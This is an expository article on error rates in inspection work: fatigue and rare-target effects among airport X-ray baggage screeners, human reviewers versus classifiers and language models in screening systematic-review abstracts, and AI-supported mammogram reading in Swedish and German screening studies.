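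Each officer judged images for two hours without a break. A full set had 1,000 images of carry-on items, of which 99 contained a threat. Another 99 showed the same bags with the threat removed, so the researchers could compare an officer's answers on two nearly identical images. The other 802 were ordinary harmless bags. Some officers had to stop the belt for every bag, while others could let it run. Some saw the kind of luggage found in the faster lanes for vetted passengers.

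In slides on the finished dataset, Speed and colleagues report that officers judged an average of 467 bags each, at a rate of one every 15 seconds. The slowest officer judged 85 bags and the fastest judged all 1,000.

In 2019 slides with the same title, the researchers said they could not share the results at that time, and no figures on how accuracy and speed changed over the two hours appear to have come out since.

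This is a pity, because the study was large enough to answer the question. The officers made 87,438 judgements, about 7,300 in each ten-minute period, and about 730 of those 7,300 were of bags with threats. If the officers missed 20% of threats in one period, chance would usually change the miss rate in another period by less than about four percentage points, so a larger rise would have stood out. The data would be much less informative about any one officer, who saw only about four threats every ten minutes. They would not give the miss rate at a real checkpoint either, because about 10% of the images contained a threat, and threats are much rarer at real checkpoints.

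### The vigilance decrement

A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a watch goes on. In Mackworth's classic experiment, published in 1948, Royal Air Force radar operators watched a hand move around a clock-like dial and had to report its occasional jumps. They began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes and performed worst after about half an hour. Short breaks restored their performance, and a small dose of amphetamine at least partly restored it.

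Later researchers have repeated the result many times. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 vigilance studies and found that the decline depended on how quickly events arrived and on whether people had to remember what the target looked like. However, none of the signals in those studies lasted longer than a second and a half, so someone who looked away at the wrong moment could not look again. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the officer decides, and the officer can stop the belt or run it backwards. Speed and colleagues therefore doubt that Mackworth's clock is a good model for baggage screening.

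Studies of other inspection jobs give mixed results. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) cites one in which experts looking for noxious weeds from a helicopter detected far fewer in the afternoon than in the morning. In another study it cites, aircraft inspectors worked for four hours, taking breaks when they wanted, and showed no significant change.

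One study used data from 66 certified airline screeners, who looked at X-ray images for four hours or until they had judged 1,000. The screeners detected fewer threats in the third and fourth hours than in the first, but they raised fewer false alarms from the second hour onwards and answered faster. For security reasons, the published rates are multiplied by an undisclosed constant, so they show the direction of the changes but not their size.

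### Ability and willingness

When hits and false alarms fall together, the screeners may see as well as before but flag less. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. If the hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, then:

Discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

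A higher d′ means a better ability to tell targets from harmless items. A higher c means more reluctance to flag anything.

A screener who misses 10% of targets and flags 5% of harmless bags has a d′ of 2.93. If the screener becomes more reluctant to flag bags and flags only 1% of harmless ones, the miss rate nearly triples to 27%, even though d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from harmless bags, stays the same.

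Ghylin and colleagues used this kind of test, found no change in their screeners' discrimination over the four hours, and concluded that the criterion had shifted. They also estimated that screeners spent less time actively searching each image as the hours passed, so the shift may not be purely a change in "willingness". A screener who stops looking sooner will find fewer threats and fewer suspicious-looking harmless objects. This will appear in the statistics as a shift in criterion, even though the screener never saw the threat and so never decided to let it through.

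The usual formula can also mislead. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested professional screeners in a simulated task and found that d′ was less valid than a related measure with a slope of about 0.6, meaning that hits change more slowly than false alarms as the criterion moves. With that slope, the miss rate of the screener in the example would rise from 10% to only 19%. But d′ would also rise, from 2.9 to 3.2, so a researcher relying on it would report that the screener had become more skilful rather than more reluctant.

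The same experiment compared screeners who worked for 60 minutes without a break with others who rested for ten minutes after every 20. Neither group's performance declined over the hour. The breaks made the work less distressing but not more accurate.

### Test images in real bags

Nobody knows how many threats get through a working checkpoint, so the miss rate for real threats can't be measured directly. Many airports instead test officers with threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a prohibited item to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4% of them. It records whether the officer flags the item and gives the officer immediate feedback. This is like planting known bad orders in the clerk's queue, but on a far larger scale.

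In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these test images, which 728 screeners at a European airport had judged over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to bring prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who did better on the test images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect some real ability to detect prohibited items.

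The test-image results understate how often screeners miss real threats, though. The screeners missed the item in 21% of the covert tests but missed fewer of the test images, about 10% in the later years. An earlier study at another airport had found that screeners considered about a third of the test images unrealistic. Screeners may also have come to recognise pictures they had seen before.

Scoring individual screeners also takes a lot of data. About 100 test images per screener were enough for a rough comparison in the earlier years, but a highly reliable comparison (a reliability of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) took an average of 481, more than the 345 that the average screener saw in six months.

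Some reported figures are much worse than 21%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. Covert tests can also cover manual searches and pat-downs, so such a figure is not necessarily the miss rate for reading X-ray images.

### Fatigue on real shifts

Researchers can also use test images to track miss rates through a real shift. Meuter and Lacherez did this in 2016 for sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners had few images to judge, their hit rate was stable. When they judged more than 5.4 a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

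In Buser and colleagues' 2023 field study, which lasted four months, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups missed between 14% and 15% of the test images. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell with time only when the workload was high. The coefficients of the study's statistical model imply that the miss rate at high workload rose from about 13% fairly early in a session to about 19% fairly late.

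Only 15% of the images were screened under high workload, so high workload had little effect on the overall miss rate. Differences between screeners explained far more of the variation in hit rates than time, workload, time of day and date combined.

The screeners in the long sessions could stop when they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline. Stopping early probably didn't hide much, since they recorded a reason of their own for it in only 129 of 1,170 sessions.

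The screeners sped up and sent fewer bags for manual search. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's theory that people on a long search save effort by working faster, which makes them less likely to answer that a target is present. The pattern doesn't fit boredom, which should cause the most misses when there is little to look at. It doesn't fit simple exhaustion well either, since tired people would be expected to slow down. The study can't fully confirm Rubinstein's theory because the false-alarm rate is unknown. Screeners rejected about 11 to 12% of all bags, but some of those bags did contain something prohibited, such as a bottle of water.

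### Why rare targets get missed

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it doesn't depend on fatigue. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers searching artificial baggage-like images. When half of the images had a target, the volunteers missed about 7% of targets. When only 1% did, the miss rate was about four times as high, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts.

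In a second set of experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues showed volunteers the same threats at different frequencies. The most direct evidence from experienced professionals comes from medicine. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session.

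| Who searched | Miss rate when half the images had a target | Miss rate when targets were rare |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteers, 2005 | 7% | about 30%, at 1% prevalence |
| Volunteers, 2007 | about 20% | over 40%, at 2% prevalence |
| Radiologists (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30%, in routine practice |

Airport officers also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained American screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of threats in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

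One objection is that volunteers in these experiments press the "no target" button so often that they start pressing it out of habit, before they have finished looking. That seems to explain some results, but not the whole low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to remove the effect. Making people wait before answering didn't work, nor did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Adding a second searcher had mixed results.

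Screeners seem to miss rare targets mostly because they become less willing to report a target, not because they lose the ability to detect one. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report the general finding that hits and false alarms both fall when targets become rare, and that people answer "no target" sooner. The professional screeners in the 2020 simulation also shifted their criterion for reporting a target.

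The best evidence for this view may be an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues describe. Taylor's team asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, rather than say whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, and people often picked the target when there was one. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. In those experiments at least, people could find the rare target but were reluctant to accept that it was one.

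Their reluctance would make sense if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, because someone trying to make as few errors as possible should demand much stronger evidence when 2% of bags have a target than when half do. But a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary search.

Willingness is only part of the explanation. Donnelly and colleagues also report that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they can miss a target because they never looked at it.

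Becker's team found a partial remedy. Students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, into the 250 real ones, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the extra displays mainly improved detection of whichever kind appeared in them more often.

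This suggests that an airport's test images may help officers find real threats, as well as measure their performance, by making threats seem more common, provided the images resemble real threats closely enough. It also means that planting items changes the performance being measured. If a manager added 200 bad orders to a year's queue that already had 200, the clerk would see twice as many and might get better at catching them while the test lasted.

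### Is HEART's multiplier too small?

HEART's multiplier for repetitive work reaches only about 1.18 after two hours. In Meuter and Lacherez's study, busy screeners' miss rate more than doubled within half an hour, which seems to clearly contradict HEART's figure.

HEART's condition covers repetitive, undemanding work, and in both field studies the hit rate held steady when the workload was low, so a multiplier close to 1 is about right for those officers. The hit rate declined when bags were arriving quickly, which a HEART analyst would probably treat as a shortage of time, with a multiplier of up to 11. The field studies suggest that the two conditions interact, since time at the machine mattered only when the work was fast. HEART's formula does not account for this interaction.

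In the experiments above, the rarity of targets multiplied the miss rate by between two and four. This prevalence effect is present from the start of a session, so neither a short shift nor a rest break would remove it. An analyst who used HEART's multiplier for repetition to cover all the tedium of baggage screening would leave out what may be the larger cause of misses.

### Software that looks for explosives

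Many X-ray machines now have software that marks areas of an image that might contain explosives. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the following ranges for machines that take X-ray images from several angles, and contrasts these machines with newer scanners that use computed tomography (CT) to build a three-dimensional image.

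| Type of machine | Miss rate for explosives | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-view X-ray | 10 to 25% | 6 to 20% |
| CT | 20% or less | 5% or less |

The X-ray figures come from a 2018 source, although Huegli and colleagues still used them in 2025. The CT figures are more a description of what the technology can achieve than a test result. More recent public figures from working checkpoints are scarce.

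These miss rates aren't directly comparable with the 14 to 15% for screeners on test images, or the 21% in covert tests, because the software looks only for explosives, while the officers were also looking for guns, knives and other items. The software doesn't get tired or speed up on a busy morning. Its alarm threshold also stays where the engineers set it, however long it has been since the last real threat, so it doesn't show the prevalence effect seen in human screeners.

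### Officers working with an imperfect aid

In many airports the software doesn't decide anything. It marks an area, and the officer judges whether the alarm is right. In principle this should work better than either alone. If the officer and the software make independent errors, the best possible combination has a discrimination of:

d′ of the team = √(d′ of the officer² + d′ of the software²)

If both members of a team have a d′ of 2, either one alone would miss 36% of targets at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ideal team would have a d′ of 2.83 and miss 12% at the same false-alarm rate.

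People usually gain less from an aid than they could. Huegli and colleagues cite several experiments, by Bartlett and McCarley among others, in which people used an aid's advice suboptimally, so the person and aid together performed below their potential. Ideal use would require weighing the advice on every item exactly according to the aid's accuracy and the person's own confidence. In practice, people who have seen many false alarms start to ignore the alarms. An alarm in the wrong place can also draw attention away from the rest of the image. In a 2005 experiment, students searching simulated baggage images benefited from correct markers but missed most of the targets when the marker was in the wrong place.

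Huegli's team tested this using results from 99 professional airport screeners, who each judged 534 realistic images with the help of a simulated explosives detector. The detector marked 75% of the bombs and gave false alarms on 7% of the other images, rates typical of machines in use. For one group of screeners, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags that contained some other prohibited item, with the marker in the wrong place. A third group saw both kinds.

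With the detector's help, screeners found 90 to 93% of the bombs, and the type of false alarm made no significant difference. Together they therefore missed 7 to 10%, while the detector alone missed 25%. The screeners were also good at telling correct alarms from false ones. For one category of other prohibited items, misplaced markers lowered the hit rate by about eight percentage points. The researchers expect a larger effect at real checkpoints, because 24% of their images contained a prohibited item and such items are much rarer in real baggage.

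The experiment had no group without the detector, so it can't show how much the detector helped the screeners or how far they fell short of the ideal team. It does show that a detector for one kind of target can make people worse at finding another, which a miss rate for explosives alone would not reveal.

Huegli and colleagues recommend automatically sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, while the officer still inspects all the images for anything the software missed. If the second search were perfect, the only bombs to get through would be those that both the software and the officer had missed. With a 25% miss rate for the software and 20% for the officer, 5% of bombs would get through if their errors were independent. If they tended to miss the same bombs, to the degree that THERP calls high dependence, 15% would. This would require a manual search of every harmless bag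 that sets off the alarm, about one in 14 with the detector in the experiment and at most one in 20 with a good CT scanner.

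## Screening research abstracts: reviewers against software

A systematic review gathers all the existing research on one question, such as whether a drug works. Reviewers search databases with deliberately broad terms, which can return tens of thousands of records, and read each title and abstract to decide whether to get the full paper. Most records are irrelevant. Excluding a relevant record (a miss) is worse than keeping an irrelevant one (a false alarm). Reviewers can correct a false alarm in the few minutes it takes to check the full paper, but usually nobody looks again at an excluded record.

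For this reason two people usually screen every record independently, and many teams keep a record if either reviewer picks it. The work is slow, and Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, mention an earlier review of animal research that took about 18 person-months to screen 33,184 records.

Screening abstracts is more like the clerk's task than the airport officer's, because reviewers compare a short text with written criteria and have no queue of passengers waiting. It takes more judgement than the clerk's task, though, since an abstract may not mention the feature that would make the study relevant. Reviewers later read the full papers for the records that passed, so researchers can check those decisions against the full text, but they usually can't do this for records that both reviewers excluded.

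### One decision in nine

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 medical reviews that one American research centre carried out between 2010 and 2017. Two of the centre's 85 reviewers and collaborators screened each of the 139,467 records in these reviews. The study counted a reviewer's decision on an abstract as an error if it did not match the final list of included studies, which the team drew up after reading the full papers.

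By this definition, 10.76% of decisions were errors. The rate ranged from 5.8% in haematology to 21.1% in primary care.

The paper does not say how many of the errors were false inclusions and how many were false exclusions, but its other figures set limits. Of every 100 records, about 18 passed abstract screening and 5.5 ended up in the review. Two reviewers make 200 decisions on 100 records, so an error rate of 10.76% means about 21.5 errors. At least one reviewer must have picked each study on the final list, which leaves room for at most one false exclusion per study, or 5.5 in all. The other 16 errors, about three quarters of the total, must be false inclusions. (These are averages across the reviews, so the split is approximate.)

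False exclusions matter most in a systematic review, and we can learn very little about them from the 10.76% figure. With 5.5 relevant studies each, the two reviewers had 11 chances to miss one. The published figures are consistent with 0 to 5.5 misses, so an individual reviewer's miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that software with error rates similar to people's is likely to be adequate. But the overall error rate is a poor standard here, as it was for the clerk, because a program that excluded every record without reading it would have an error rate of 5.5%, half the reviewers' rate.

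Many of the false inclusions are not really mistakes either. A careful reviewer passes an abstract whose relevance is unclear, and the study counts this as an error if the full paper turns out to be irrelevant. The study also misses the worst errors, because a relevant record that both reviewers excluded never reaches the final list and so counts as two correct decisions.

### Using software to find human mistakes

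Bannach-Brown's team found some of these hidden errors with a classifier, a program that learns from the words in records people have already sorted. The team was reviewing animal studies of depression. Two people had screened 5,749 records, and a third had settled their disagreements.

The researchers divided the records into five parts, trained the classifier on four and used it to score the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Every record's score therefore came from a version of the classifier that had not been trained on the human decision about that record. An experienced reviewer then rechecked records, starting with those where the score and the human decision differed most, and stopped once the original decision had been right five times in a row.

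This happened after 75 records. The people had been wrong on 47 of them and the classifier on 28. The 47 errors are 0.8% of the 5,749 records, and in 36 of them the team had excluded a relevant study.

The 0.8% is a flattering figure for the team because most of the records were easy to exclude. After the corrections there were 785 relevant records (the paper gives 795, apparently a subtraction error). Two reviewers and a referee had missed 36 of those, or 4.6%. In a separate set of 1,251 records used to test the classifier, the researchers found that eight of the 163 relevant studies, or 4.9%, had been wrongly excluded.

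If the rechecking was accurate, both the 0.8% and the 4.6% are lower bounds, because the reviewer looked at only 75 records and stopped at a fairly arbitrary point. The method also can't find mistakes that the classifier shares with the human screeners. The classifier may well share some, because it was trained on their decisions and would have learned any mistake they made consistently.

Bannach-Brown's 0.8% is far below Wang's 10.76% mainly because the two studies count different things. Wang's team counted errors in each reviewer's own decisions, while Bannach-Brown's counted the errors left after a second reviewer and a referee had resolved disagreements. There were 281 disagreements, about six times as many as the 47 errors, and in each of them one of the two reviewers must have been wrong. The studies also judged errors against different answer keys. Wang's team used the list of studies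 still included after a full-text reading, so cautious inclusions counted as errors, while Bannach-Brown's used a second look at selected records. The two figures are therefore compatible, and neither is the miss rate of a single reviewer.

The classifier did well on the 1,251 test records, missing 1.3% of the relevant ones and flagging 14% of the irrelevant ones. But the researchers chose the cut-off score using the same records, so these figures slightly overstate its accuracy.

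### Language models against reviewers

A classifier of this kind needs thousands of human decisions to learn from, whereas a team can use a large language model from the first day of a review because it needs only the written criteria. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared these language models with people on the same records.

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) used 23 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict review methods. Six models and three researchers each screened 800 records. The answer key was the list of studies included in each published review.

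Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues built a screening system called otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports their test of it against graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. They treated the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the correct answers. The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, identifies the screening model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a 2026 conference abstract with the same title as the paper, Cao describes the human comparison as a traditional workflow with two reviewers.

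The most recent comparison is by Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. Their review was about how people read social meaning into someone's gaze. The lead reviewer screened 1,131 records alone, and four trained assistants split the same records so that each was screened by one assistant. The models then screened all of them. The lead reviewer also read the full papers and decided which were relevant, so the lead reviewer's screening was scored against their own decisions.

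The table converts the published sensitivities and specificities into miss rates and false-alarm rates. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination used for airport screeners, calculated from those rates.

| Study | Who or what screened | Records | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sanghera and colleagues | Three researchers, separately | 800 | 23 to 28% | 4 to 5% | 2.4 to 2.5 |
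| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 800 | 18% | 3% | 2.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 800 | 9% | 10% | 2.6 |
| otto-SR | Two reviewers | 32,357 | 18% | 2% | 3.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 32,357 | 3% | 2% | 3.9 |
| Figalová and colleagues | Lead reviewer | 1,131 | 17% | 33% | 1.4 |
| | Four assistants | 1,131 | 18% | 38% | 1.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 1,131 | 17% | 37% | 1.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,131 | 16% | 58% | 0.8 |

Error rates can be compared safely only within a study. For example, the false-alarm rates in the gaze review are high partly because they cover only records that passed at least one of the original screens, which leaves out the records that were easiest to exclude.

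The otto-SR result favors software most clearly. The software missed less than a fifth as many relevant studies as the human pair at almost the same false-alarm rate, so it was better at telling relevant records from irrelevant ones, not just including more records.

GPT-4o's advantage over the three researchers came more from a looser criterion for inclusion than from a better ability to tell relevant studies from irrelevant ones. Sanghera's team wrote prompts that favoured inclusion to different degrees, and GPT-4o did best with the one that favoured it most. It missed far fewer relevant studies than the researchers but flagged at least twice as many irrelevant ones, and its d′ was only slightly higher. An older model, GPT-3.5, missed nothing when the prompt strongly favoured inclusion, but it also flagged 61% of the irrelevant records. A sentence in the prompt can change a model's criterion,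 unlike an airport officer's.

The team also ran five of the models on 119,695 records. GPT-4o missed 10% of the relevant records and flagged 5% of the irrelevant ones. This larger set tests false alarms thoroughly but adds almost no information about misses, because it contains the same 271 relevant studies as the smaller set. Relevant studies were so rare in it that only about 4% of the records GPT-4o flagged were relevant.

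The researchers' miss rates of 23 to 28% may not apply to ordinary screening. About a third of the 800 records were relevant, far more than in a real search, so the rates could be too low if reviewers miss more when targets are rare, as X-ray screeners do. The rates could also be too high, because the researchers were not specialists in the 23 topics and the published reviews may describe their criteria less fully than the Cochrane authors understood them. The Cochrane authors have 100% sensitivity in the study only because their own decisions are the answer key.

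Earlier research that Sanghera and colleagues cite put the miss rate at 13% for one trained reviewer and 3% for two. The human pair in the otto-SR study missed 18%. One possible reason is that the pair settled their disagreements instead of passing every record that either of them had picked. The project page shows "conflict resolution" as a step in the traditional workflow, and at that step one reviewer could persuade the other to drop a correct inclusion. Otto-SR's sixfold advantage over two reviewers might almost disappear against a pair who missed only 3%.

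### Which model, and how people use it

These results apply only to the models tested, and developers have since released stronger models than any in the table. Research on screening lags behind new releases. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, published in August 2026, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which were all well over a year old by then. The published miss rates are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

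Error rates do not simply fall with each new model, however. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1 but missed five times as large a share of relevant studies. The most likely reason is the difference in subject. Medical reviews usually have fairly concrete criteria, such as a drug, a disease and a type of trial, but the gaze review required judging whether a study treated eye movements as socially meaningful. People also found this hard; the lead reviewer and the assistants disagreed on 27% of the records.

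The procedure also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 missed 17% of the relevant studies when the researchers gave it the records in files of about 100, and 33% when they uploaded all 1,131 in one file. File size may not be the only cause, because they ran each arrangement on a particular day through the ordinary chat website. But a team that knew only the model's name could easily have underestimated the miss rate by about half.

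Software's errors on abstracts are mostly misjudgements. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined disagreements between people and small, cheap models in six software-engineering reviews in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that a truck maker is not part of the software industry. Models also included papers about testing AI in a review of AI used for testing, although the criteria explained the difference. Sometimes a model gave a correct reason but the wrong decision, apparently because the criterion contained a negative.

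Mäntylä's team attributed only five of 108 disagreements to possible human error, compared with 47 of 75 in Bannach-Brown's experiment. Some of the difference arose because Bannach-Brown's reviewer started with the most extreme disagreements. Her classifier was also trained on her own team's decisions, so a large disagreement often meant that someone had departed from the team's usual practice. Mäntylä's models had only the written criteria, and disagreements often arose because the models applied the criteria differently from the reviewers. In one case, however, both models identified a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team that both human reviewers had overlooked.

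### Software as the second reviewer

A review team can also keep one human reviewer and replace the other with software. Whether this works depends on how much the two tend to make errors on the same records, and Figalová's team published enough detail to calculate this dependence. In all the pairs below, a record passes if either check picks it.

| First check | Second check | Relevant studies the first missed | Of these, the second also missed |
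|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lead reviewer | Four assistants | 54 | 6 (11%) |
| Lead reviewer | GPT-5.4 | 54 | 9 (17%) |
| Four assistants | GPT-5.4 | 56 | 20 (36%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 again | 55 | 40 (73%) |

Each check missed 17 or 18% of relevant studies on its own, so if errors were independent, every row of the last column would show about that percentage. GPT-5.4's errors were close to independent of the lead reviewer's. GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer together missed 2.8% of the 316 relevant studies, while the lead reviewer and the assistants together missed 1.9%. Both pairs passed almost exactly the same number of records for full reading. The assistants spent 27 hours on the screening, while running GPT-5.4 took perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention.

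Running the same model twice was much less useful. With the same prompt and files, the two runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 relevant ones. Even so, the second run repeated nearly three quarters of the first run's misses, a stronger dependence than THERP's "high" level. A reader could not tell from the overall miss rates alone, 17.4% and 17.1%, that the runs disagreed on so many records or that combining them helps so little.

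Combining two different models may work better. In *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity*, GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro screened 736 records from 16 Cochrane reviews, and a record passed if either model picked it. The pair missed one of 330 relevant studies but also passed half of the 406 irrelevant ones. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and the correct answers were again taken from the original reviews' final decisions.

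In the gaze review, the pairs that include the lead reviewer probably look better than they should. That reviewer alone decided which full papers were relevant, and someone who has already picked an abstract may be more inclined to accept the paper. A second person reading the full papers would have made the comparison fairer. Seven relevant studies turned up in only one of the nine screens. Humans found all seven, and the lead reviewer found six of them.

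### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons use human reviewers' decisions as the answer key, and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 abstracts correctly, but the key is wrong on 20 of them. The program's answers differ from the key on those 20, so its measured error rate is 2% although its true error rate is zero.

Its measured miss rate depends on which abstracts the key gets wrong:

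| Errors in the key | Relevant abstracts, according to the key | Measured miss rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 relevant abstracts marked irrelevant | 80 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 20 irrelevant abstracts marked relevant | 120 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 2% of each group marked wrongly | 116 | 15.5% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the key wrongly excludes 2 of the 100 relevant abstracts and wrongly includes 18 of the 900 irrelevant ones, so it lists 116 as relevant (98 + 18). The perfect program rejects the 18, and the test counts them as misses, which gives a miss rate of 15.5% (18/116).

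The problem gets worse as relevant abstracts become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 were relevant and the key was still wrong on 2% of each group, about half of the abstracts it listed as relevant would be mistakes, so a perfect program would appear to miss about half of the relevant abstracts.

For a program that makes errors of its own, independently of the key's, the measured error rate is:

measured error = e + k − 2ek

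If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a program that is wrong on 1% of abstracts will have a measured error rate of about 3%, provided its errors rarely overlap with the key's. A program that repeats all the key's mistakes and makes no others is wrong on 2% of abstracts, but its measured error rate is 0%. If the overlap is unknown, a measured error rate of 2% is compatible with any true rate from 0 to 4%.

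In Bannach-Brown's test, the classifier correctly flagged the eight studies that people had wrongly excluded, even though a classifier trained on a team's decisions is especially likely to repeat the team's mistakes. The uncorrected answer key counted these studies as false alarms. Correcting the key alone lowered the classifier's measured false-alarm rate from 14.0% to 13.3%, and retraining the classifier on the corrected decisions lowered it to 11.7%.

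Wrong inclusions in the key distort a measured miss rate more, as the second row of the table shows. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports two sensitivities for GPT-4o on the same review of treatments for anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure. The model missed none of the studies that survived full-text screening, but it missed up to 42% of the abstracts that reviewers had passed, depending on the batch of records. Many of those missed abstracts were presumably ones that cautious reviewers had passed and later rejected, so the final list of studies is the better key for measuring misses.

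Even a published review's final list of studies can be badly incomplete. When Cao's team used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, they found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 may be newer than those reviews. If a researcher scored a program against the published lists, any eligible study that the original reviewers had overlooked would be counted as an error when the program included it.

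Rechecking every record on which the program and the key differ corrects some errors in the key, but it biases the comparison in the program's favour. Each correction turns an apparent program error into a correct answer, while mistakes that the program and the key share are never checked. A fair recheck also needs a random sample of the records on which they match, read by someone who hasn't seen either answer.

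In the gaze review, the two human screens and two of the models all excluded the same 209 records, so nobody read those papers. A later run of GPT-5.4 selected 13 of them. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but the other two needed a full reading, which came too late to be counted. One person could have read all 209 in about 24 hours, at the seven minutes per paper that Wang and colleagues quote for full-text screening.

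## Reading mammograms: trials in routine screening

Researchers can check readers' decisions more reliably in breast screening than in abstract screening, because a missed cancer usually keeps growing until someone finds it, and screening programmes record these later diagnoses. The programmes also screen large numbers of women, and trained staff read the X-ray images (mammograms) as part of their ordinary work. Studies in Sweden and Germany have compared mammogram reading with and without artificial intelligence (AI) in more than 560,000 women.

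Cancers in screening mammograms are about as rare as targets in the clerk's queue, or rarer. In these two studies, radiologists found cancer in five to seven of every 1,000 women, so a reader typically examines the images of 150 to 200 women for each cancer found.

### Double reading and interval cancers

Most screening programmes outside the United States use double reading, in which two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms. If they disagree, or in some places if either finds something suspicious, a panel decides whether to recall her for more tests. A recall is a false alarm if the woman turns out not to have cancer.

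The two readings are not always independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five British screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A THERP analyst would expect some dependence between the two readings.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives an estimate of sensitivity:

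Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

In Germany the figure was 69.9 to 71.7% between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. By this measure, pairs of radiologists missed about three in ten cancers.

Many of those were not mistakes, though. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% were plain misses, that 41% had shown nothing, even to someone who knew about the cancer, and that the rest had shown only minimal signs. Some interval cancers are too small to see, or not yet there, on the day of the screening. But the formula also leaves out any missed cancer that grows slowly enough to go unnoticed until the next screening.

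### The Swedish randomised trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. They later excluded 19 of the women.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images.

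*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which took longer to collect.

| | Radiologists with AI | Standard double reading |
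|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
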